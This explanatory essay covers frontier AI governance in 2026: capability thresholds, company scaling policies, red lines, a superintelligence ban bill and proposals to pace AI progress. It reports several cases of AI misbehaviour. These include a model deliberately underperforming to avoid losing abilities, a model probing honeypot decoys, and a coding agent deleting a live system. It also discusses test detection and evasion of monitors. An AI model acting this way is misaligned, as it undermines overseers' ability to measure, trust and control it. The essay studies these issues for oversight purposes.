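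By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and closer monitoring among the new restrictions. In OpenAI's tests of the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

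This is better evidence that a guardrail can work than anything the White House accord has produced so far. OpenAI wrote down a threshold years before it mattered, noticed when a model approached it, and accepted a delay. But OpenAI also wrote the definition, judged the test results and decided when the safeguards were good enough. The threshold contains no number, only words like "many" and "hardened", and the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is just as vague. The safeguards blocked 91.5% of prohibited requests, so about one in twelve got through. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Monitoring and account bans should lower that chance, but an outsider can't calculate by how much, or say at what figure OpenAI would have stopped the release.

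A Critical rating does not rule out release either. On 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model also rated Critical, which specialises in finding software flaws and ways to exploit them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Such a tool is also useful to defenders, which is the main argument for restricting access to a dangerous ability rather than banning it.

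### How the companies' policies compare

Twelve companies had published policies of this kind by December 2025. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, and Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development.

Even companies with thresholds for the same danger define it differently. METR's quotations allow a comparison of four that concern beginners, or near-beginners, making biological or chemical weapons:

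| Company | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | What they can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it |
| OpenAI ("High") | A novice with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Cause harm in a set of reference scenarios |
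| Microsoft ("High") | Someone of medium skill, or an expert | "Meaningful uplift" | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a novel one for the expert |

The baseline matters because small gains can add up across models. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by three percentage points over its predecessor. After five models the total gain is fifteen points, but a company that compared each model only with the last would never see more than three. OpenAI avoids this by fixing its baseline at 2021, and DeepMind by comparing its models with a world that has no generative AI. Adjectives like "meaningful" are harder to define.

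Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 54%.

These scores measure what the companies promise in their documents, not how safely they behave, and scoring them takes a good deal of judgement. The standard is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades of accidents to learn from. The scores for individual areas are more informative than the totals. On governance (who decides, who checks and who audits), combining the companies' best practices would yield 75%, while the median company scored 20%, so the companies evidently know how to do this but mostly haven't promised to. On analysing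 and evaluating risk, even the combined best practices reached only 39%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Most made almost no commitments to look for dangers outside their predefined categories. Many used phrases like "may consider" for the biggest decisions, such as pausing development, and left unclear who could overrule whom. For a regulator, this vague wording is the main defect, because a company that says only that it "may consider pausing" cannot violate that commitment.

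### When the threshold moves

Companies can also rewrite these policies whenever they like. Some revisions add detail, as in March 2025, when Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. The next revision, in May 2025, narrowed Anthropic's promise to protect its more dangerous models' weights from theft. The promise already had an exception for highly sophisticated insiders under a foreign state's control, and the new version extended the exception to more kinds of insider, according to Anthropic's own log of changes. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard.

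Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had been the first of these policies and the best by Stelling and colleagues' scoring. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set capability levels, specified the protections each one required, and included a commitment to pause. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in favour of more flexible responses. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies instead on a safety roadmap and on risk reports that outside reviewers examine, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

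There is a decent argument for the change. If the most careful company stops and the others don't, less careful companies will lead the frontier, and the world may be no safer. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, so an exception for that case removes most of its value. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the earlier versions with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own policies and with inspiring parts of the California and New York laws. He also complains that Anthropic has more or less given up on hard barriers to release and now relies on arguments that it considers reasonable itself.

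A written pledge doesn't fully determine what a company does, though. Anthropic paused training after the break-ins of July 2026 even though it no longer had its old pledge.

OpenAI has changed its framework too, dropping persuasion in 2025 from the dangerous abilities it had tracked since 2023. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework again as its models approach or cross thresholds that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI needs to, because the current version has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so Astra's successors could become far better at hacking without triggering any new duty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI guards against this by requiring measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

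Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to tell sensible adaptation from quiet weakening when a company doesn't log changes to its policy and the reasons for them. California law now helps somewhat by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published policy. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, so it can lower its risk of fines by promising less. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is not yet clear exactly what would count as a violation.

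### What a test can miss

The measurement problem would remain even with better wording, because a test result is only a lower limit on what a model can do. A successful break-in shows that the model can break into that system, but a model that fails may still have the ability, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions, given it too little time or stopped too early.

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in every 200 attempts. Testers who try 50 times have a 78% chance of seeing no success (0.995^50). A criminal group that tries 1,000 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A sensible rule should therefore take effect when the company can't rule out a dangerous ability, even if it has no proof of one, as OpenAI's did in August. Yet METR found that only seven of the twelve companies had committed to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing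 it.

This problem is less serious for cybersecurity, because testers can give a model real software and see whether the exploit works. In biology, nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a pandemic virus, so Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR describes, used substitutes: trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks involved in acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. Each differs from actually making a virus, where laboratory skill may matter more than information. Mowshowitz observes that after more than two years of these policies, there was still no agreement about how much risk the models posed, particularly in biology.

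Tests also become less useful once every leading model gets nearly everything right, because they can no longer show which model is more dangerous. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, reports in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that some frontier systems have already matched or beaten the human baseline on particular kinds of task. This is a problem for companies like xAI and Magic, whose policies rely heavily on benchmark scores. A numerical threshold is clear, but it may stop being useful when the benchmark it is based on does.

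A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It could even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In late 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents stating that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model deliberately gave wrong answers. The same behaviour on a test of weapons knowledge could make a model appear to be below a threshold it had crossed.

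This possibility also makes good results harder to interpret. OpenAI gave Astra difficult tasks in an environment containing honeypots, decoy systems that it was not supposed to touch. Astra stayed within its task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of comparable tests. Either better behavior or a better ability to spot traps would produce this result, though better behavior is the simplest explanation. Developers can look for clues in the reasoning a model writes out before acting, but this works only while models write down what they are really doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes efforts to measure how reliable the method is. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits,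 says that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

Finally, the system people use is rarely the one the company tested. A browser, a database or extra thinking time can add to a model's abilities after testing. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its safety documentation to cover Dots, always-on agents powered by the same model. OpenAI could do that because Dots is its own product, but it can't do the same for every system that customers build.

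*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap between evaluation and real use the central problem in detecting a loss of control over AI. Its example is a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage. It was working as designed and would have scored well on a test of programming ability.

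### Lines that nobody may cross

An if-then rule lets a company continue once it has the right safeguards. A red line doesn't. The best-known attempt to list some came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computing's Turing Award, agreed on five. No AI system should:

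- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

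Some of these lines prohibit an act and others prohibit an ability. The difference now matters because OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Read literally, the fourth line probably prohibits such a model from existing. A defender of OpenAI would reply that Astra's safeguards stop it from attacking anyone, so the system as sold isn't "able" to. If that reply is right, the red line is in effect an if-then rule with strict safeguards. Otherwise, at least one company crossed the line in 2026 and then put the model on sale.

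A prohibition on acts is easier to apply because investigators can establish whether a model broke into a bank. But they can do so only afterwards, which is too late to prevent a pandemic. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the same group of scientists tried to combine the two approaches by proposing red lines that depend on both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it. This is sensible in principle, but inclination is even harder to measure than ability, especially in a model that may detect when it is being watched.

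In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It left governments to decide the exact lines, which helped attract signatures but postponed the hardest part. A few weeks before the deadline, no agreement was close.

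China has gone further than most governments in naming the dangers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. American companies' models had already escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. But the framework is guidance, not law, and it sets no measured level at which a Chinese developer must stop.

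Some Chinese experts want capability thresholds set in advance. The World Internet Conference's report recommends them, along with testing before deployment and the means to shut a system down, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. People from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei contributed, and so did two of the SaferAI researchers who scored the Western companies' policies. The report doesn't represent their employers' positions, but it suggests that specialists in both countries could agree on the form of a rule.

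### Banning superintelligence

The most sweeping red line would prohibit superintelligence. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to do this. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require the department's approval before any advanced system could be deployed publicly. People who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty".

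Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition was narrower when they unveiled the bill on 23 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

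The change of wording may decide whether the bill bans future systems or ones already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day of the first announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning. Such a system arguably "matches" humans across a broad range of tasks. Whether it "exceeds" them across most domains depends on which domains count and which humans it has to beat. Astra can surely outdo the average adult at tax law, but perhaps not the best tax lawyer.

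No safe test could settle the other half of the definition, because a full demonstration that a system can disempower humanity would require it to do so. Testers would have to measure parts of the ability separately, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and then argue about whether the combined results show that the system has the full ability.

The bill also tries to draw an earlier line. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stopping well short of the real danger is the right idea, and each of these characteristics is easier to test for than superintelligence, but they may be too common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers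 in 2024, for example, were a small deception. Unless officials set a minimum degree for each characteristic, the ban could apply to much of the present industry, and courts would have to decide how much deception the law permits.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of 2026, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted. Democrats have since won both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for controls including bans on superintelligence, but warns that divided government makes it uncertain whether any law will pass. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

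#### The missing federal definition

Trump was using the word in his own sense. SI is the government's official term, and for now it has the same statutory definition as AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set, which includes a spam filter.

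The executive order that introduced the term treats this definition as temporary. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition reflecting the abilities of today's frontier systems. No proposed definition had become public by early December, but one may exist, since the order only required Kratsios to send it to the president. On 28 November, Trump posted that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The post, quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), doesn't define the term either.

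The order gives little basis for a definition. It describes frontier systems as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking creativity, neither of which a laboratory could measure. A new definition could still have practical effects, because the order also calls for any matching changes to existing statutes that mention AI. If Congress adopted a broad definition of SI and later banned "superintelligence", lawyers would have to distinguish two nearly identical terms, one covering most modern software and the other covering something that may not exist yet.

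#### Testing before the line

Even a perfect definition would leave a problem of timing. OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical by testing a model it had already built. That is early enough for a rule about release but too late for a ban on development, because by the time the result came back, the developer would already have broken the law and the weights would exist for someone to steal.

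The Sanders-Casar bill would therefore make companies submit plans before development begins. Officials would have to predict from a plan what the finished model could do. Their best evidence would probably be the planned amount of computation and the abilities of the company's previous model, so a capability ban would still depend partly on a compute estimate.

They could also require developers to test models at intervals during training and to stop training well below the prohibited level. How far below depends on how much a model can improve between tests, which becomes harder to predict as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

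## Can a rule limit the pace of progress?

A threshold is a fixed level of computation or ability that a model either has or hasn't passed. During 2026, much of the debate shifted from thresholds to the speed of progress. A pacing rule would let developers keep building more capable models, but slowly enough for testers, security staff and legislators to deal with each model before the next arrives.

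The main reason for the change is recursive self-improvement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explained the worry in 2025 through the work of Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought. If AI systems matched a company's best scientists, the company could run thousands or even millions of copies, and each generation could help design the next. That would leave less time to deal with every other risk of AI.

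AI has begun to contribute to its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" about 26% of its research and development tasks, up from none in February, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. People supervised these tasks and gave general directions. In November, the evaluator METR, which had unusually deep access to the company, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

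### An open letter and two essays

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on the agreements that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American found that the plan gave few specifics, though Anthropic did say that every leading laboratory would have to take part and credibly show that it had slowed down.

An open letter on 28 July gave the idea a much wider following. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz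 says he thinks this is partly why so many people could sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should start slowing down now. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He also answered the objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thinks that objection was right in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn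 from, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing itself. Companies would have to assess the risks before they began training a model or using it internally, and regulators could block either (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

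### Pauses and quotas

The most detailed designs are in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published about a week after the open letter. The paper defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given country, so a pacing rule needs some way to measure capability.

AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause, which it regards as a stopgap until the government can enforce something better. The government would make each frontier company spend all of its computing power on running existing models for outside customers. The company would keep earning money but have no computing power left for training, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge anyone's research. The pause's effect would depend on how "outside use" was defined. If a company arranged for a friendly customer to generate training data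 with its model, the work would count as outside use, and the company could train on the data as soon as the pause ended. The company could also generate the data itself before the pause began. During the pause, its engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, which would make the next round of development faster.

The next option allows some training. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. AI Futures Project assumes the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so the effective share would be about 10%.

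To protect the customer share, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. This would stop a friendly customer from selling training data back to the company, but it wouldn't stop one from using the model to invent a better training method and then publishing it or joining the company.

A quota also limits only the share of computing power that goes to capability work, so the amount can still grow. Suppose a company's total computing power grows fivefold in a year. The 5% left for capability work would then equal 25% of the company's original total. If training methods also became three times as efficient, that 5% could do as much as 75% of the original total could have done. This calculation is pessimistic because methods would probably improve more slowly under the quota, but a fixed percentage could still lose most of its effect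 within a year or two. AI Futures Project proposes measuring capabilities regularly and adjusting the percentages.

#### Who decides what is safety work?

It is harder to define what counts toward the 25% share. Teaching a model to notice its own mistakes makes it safer and probably also better at mathematics. The AI Futures Project expects most research to combine safety and capability in this way, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two when the company knows far more about the work.

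Its clever solution is to have inspectors check that the company has published the code and results, rather than judge whether the research was really about safety. A company would have little reason to use its safety share to improve capabilities, because it would bear the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors.

However, companies wouldn't want to run safety experiments on their most advanced designs if they had to publish the details, and they might not learn much about the models that matter from experiments on older designs. AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some details with an auditor's approval. It would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it after fixing any problems.

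A company could still meet the quota with experiments that use a lot of computing power but produce no new knowledge. Publication would make this embarrassing, but it would still be legal. The 25% quota would also be a big change for the industry. Anthropic said in September that about 6% of its research and development computing went to safety, by its own definition, while AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all computing, including what serves customers.

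### Keeping new models out of the laboratory

A rule could also restrict the tools that researchers use. Under AI Futures Project's third option, a company could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training the model at least nine months earlier. A new model could write contracts or customers' software straight away, but it couldn't help design its successor until the nine months had passed.

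Under this rule, the public would usually get a model before the company's own researchers did, so outsiders would have time to find its faults. The rule would also delay any chance for a model to sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own aims. If AI isn't much help to AI researchers, the rule would do little to slow their work, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast have less reason to oppose it.

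People could dispute what counts as "AI research". An engineer might ask a new model to speed up a database that happens to supply training data. A physicist might ask it for a better optimisation method, which a colleague then uses to train models. Neither request mentions AI, so inspectors would have to read a great deal of what staff asked the model and decide case by case. AI Futures Project thinks this "seems doable with some iteration".

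"Finished training" is just as hard to define. If a company gives a nine-month-old model better tools, more computing time per answer and a little extra training every week, the model's abilities change while its name and official completion date stay the same. The law would have to reset the model's age after any substantial change and define which changes are substantial.

### Putting a ceiling on risk

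AI Futures Project's fourth option would limit the danger of fast progress directly, since that danger is the only reason speed matters. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would average their estimates and require each company's average to stay below a ceiling.

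The illustrative ceiling is about 1% a month for each company. It comes from the following assumptions:

- At full speed, 18 months would pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.
- Going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of a takeover.
- Good regulation could reduce that to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States.
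- Three companies would be at the frontier.

Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carried an independent risk r, the chance of getting through all 54 would be (1 − r)^54. That chance is 60% when r is about 0.94%.

AI Futures Project rightly calls its own risk figure "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The group based its figure on what the United States could achieve alone rather than what a sensible person would accept.

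A monthly ceiling can also allow more total risk if it slows progress, because companies then run the permitted risk for more months. Suppose the rule works and stretches the 18 months to 30. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, they would all obey the rule, but the chance that at least one of them caused a takeover would be 60% (1 − 0.99^90), compared with about 42% over 18 months. To hold the total at 40%, the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.57%, or the law would have to limit the total as well as the monthly rate.

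Nobody can measure such a risk the way engineers measure metal fatigue. Even the event is hard to define. AI Futures Project considers early signs, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. A late definition is clearer but useless, since by then no government could enforce anything. Companies would press the assessors to accept reassuring arguments, and could satisfy the rule by getting better at writing them.

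Still, this is the only one of the four options that rewards a company for taking precautions other than slowing down. A company could lower its score by choosing a design ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its staff. A fixed share of computing power also gains most of its extra time early, while models are relatively weak. AI Futures Project would rather have the time later, when mistakes would do more harm and capable models could help with safety research.

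### A legal waiting period

Amodei's speed limit resembles the nine-month rule but covers a much shorter period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. Diario TI reports that safety work would be exempt and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

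A mandatory wait limits how quickly generations of AI models can build on each other. If a model can't work on its successor for its first 90 days, no more than about four generations can build on each other in a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six. Either wait would hardly affect a company that takes six months over each generation, but it would severely limit one that had automated everything and could otherwise produce a generation a week. The wait doesn't limit how much models improve from one generation to the next.

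The 90-day wait may delay the next model by far less than 90 days. The company could use its older model to design a training run, start the run on the first day of the wait, and have the new model ready to help when the run finished. It might also use a saved copy of the new model before training had officially ended, unless the law required a separate wait for each copy.

"Significantly more capable" has the same weakness as "meaningful" help with biological weapons. A company could train four models in a row, each not quite significantly more capable than the last, and never have to wait, unless the law compared each model with a fixed baseline.

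#### When is a human involved?

The wait is supposed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei calls that "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Taken literally, the definition is very easy to avoid, because one employee typing "make a better model" and later clicking "approve" would count as human involvement.

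Anthropic says that Claude never works on research fully autonomously, and nobody has shown otherwise. But in the 26% of tasks that Claude led, people gave only general directions, so the human role can already be small. Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering. If each agent needed one decision an hour, and a person could properly consider ten an hour, 3,000 people would have to do nothing else. A useful definition of human involvement would therefore require someone to understand the important changes and be able to reject them, though this is much harder to check than a signature.

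#### Thresholds that depend on safety

Amodei's fifth principle would tie progress to safety more directly. A government agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or use of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety and security. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, which would not limit progress from better training methods. Diario TI notes that his essay proposes no numbers for the thresholds.

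This rule has the same if-then form as those in the companies' own policies. The important differences are that the company wouldn't set the threshold and couldn't rewrite the rule when a rival caught up. The word "matching" is the weak point, because a company could offer a higher refusal rate for forbidden requests as its safety improvement. That rate is fairly easy to measure, but it gives an inspector little evidence about whether the model would sabotage a training run. Until there is an agreed measure of safety to compare with capability, the agency would have to judge whether the improvement matched the gain in capability, and the company's lawyers would dispute its decision.

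#### What Anthropic has done already

Anthropic has begun a milder version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable. By the same arithmetic, that allows as many as 26 generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei thinks even a short delay stops a new model from being used immediately to build its successor, and that the wait may grow.

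Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. During that time, Anthropic moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic also decides for itself which research falls under the safety exemption. The delay is probably real, because in October the company disclosed one of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But it is an incomplete test of the waiting rule until outsiders can see the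 dates and how staff used the exemption.

### Can anyone measure the pace?

Most of these rules work only if someone can measure how capable a model is and how much its capabilities have changed. This applies to the adjustable quotas, the word "significantly" and Amodei's thresholds.

OpenAI offered a candidate on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed tracking how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, before any later training turns it into an assistant. For a text of n tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is

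L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. OpenAI published its results on its own internal code. If it used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token is e^−L.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
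|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A run of groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will pass until they reach a stated safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models' reasoning. He didn't propose a figure or a date for the limit. Loss has one clear advantage over a FLOP count because it falls when training methods improve as well as when companies use more chips.

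OpenAI's published losses fall much more steeply in 2026 than before. The company attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

A sudden fall in loss doesn't mean that AI overall has sped up by the same amount. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and became far better at mathematics and programming, yet a pacing rule based on loss would have recorded almost no progress. The later acceleration looks so steep partly because loss had changed so little before it.

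Microsoft's AI chief says companies' scores aren't directly comparable because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Some text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows its minimum. Near that minimum, a small drop could mean a huge gain in ability, so a rule that allowed the same drop every year could become more permissive as models became more dangerous.

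A legal limit would also reverse the usual incentive, because a company close to it would want a worse score. The company could leave most computer code out of pretraining so that the model scores badly on a test of code, then teach it to program.

#### Combining many tests

The usual alternative is to combine many tests into an index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 37 benchmarks. The index includes the effects of later training, and a regulator could add secret tests that companies couldn't prepare for. But its units depend on the statistical model used to build it, so a ten-point gain near the top may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain lower down.

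METR used this index to estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, with an uncertainty interval of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If a law capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate, the same evidence would fit both a company obeying the law and one going at twice the legal limit. The acceleration is also much easier to see when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released, so a regulator who could test only public models might miss it.

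Other measures don't settle the matter. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. On the fourth, models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't concentrated on. METR's best-known measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate the trend. He finds that between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

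These measures of progress are precise enough for a regulator to tell that something has changed, but not to fine a company for exceeding a speed limit by 10%. This favours rules that an inspector can check without measuring the pace of progress, such as a 90-day wait for every new model, even though they are blunter.

### The objections

Some critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that after the November essay, Representative Greg Casar repeated his call to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If nobody knows how to control such a system, building it 90 days later doesn't help much. Amodei replies that authoritarian states might then build it first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an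 indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show how much of his case depends on rivals.

Members of the AI Futures Project agree that there should be strict limits on the pace of AI progress once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, but all of them want to pilot moderate ones immediately so that institutions get some practice.

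Others call the proposals self-serving. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) observed in September that Amodei asked everyone to slow down when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside evaluators would come from a small world of people with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. According to Diario TI, it emerged in October that Anthropic had drafted legislation to override state AI laws. This is the most awkward evidence, because the November essay says that states should be free to go further than a federal law.

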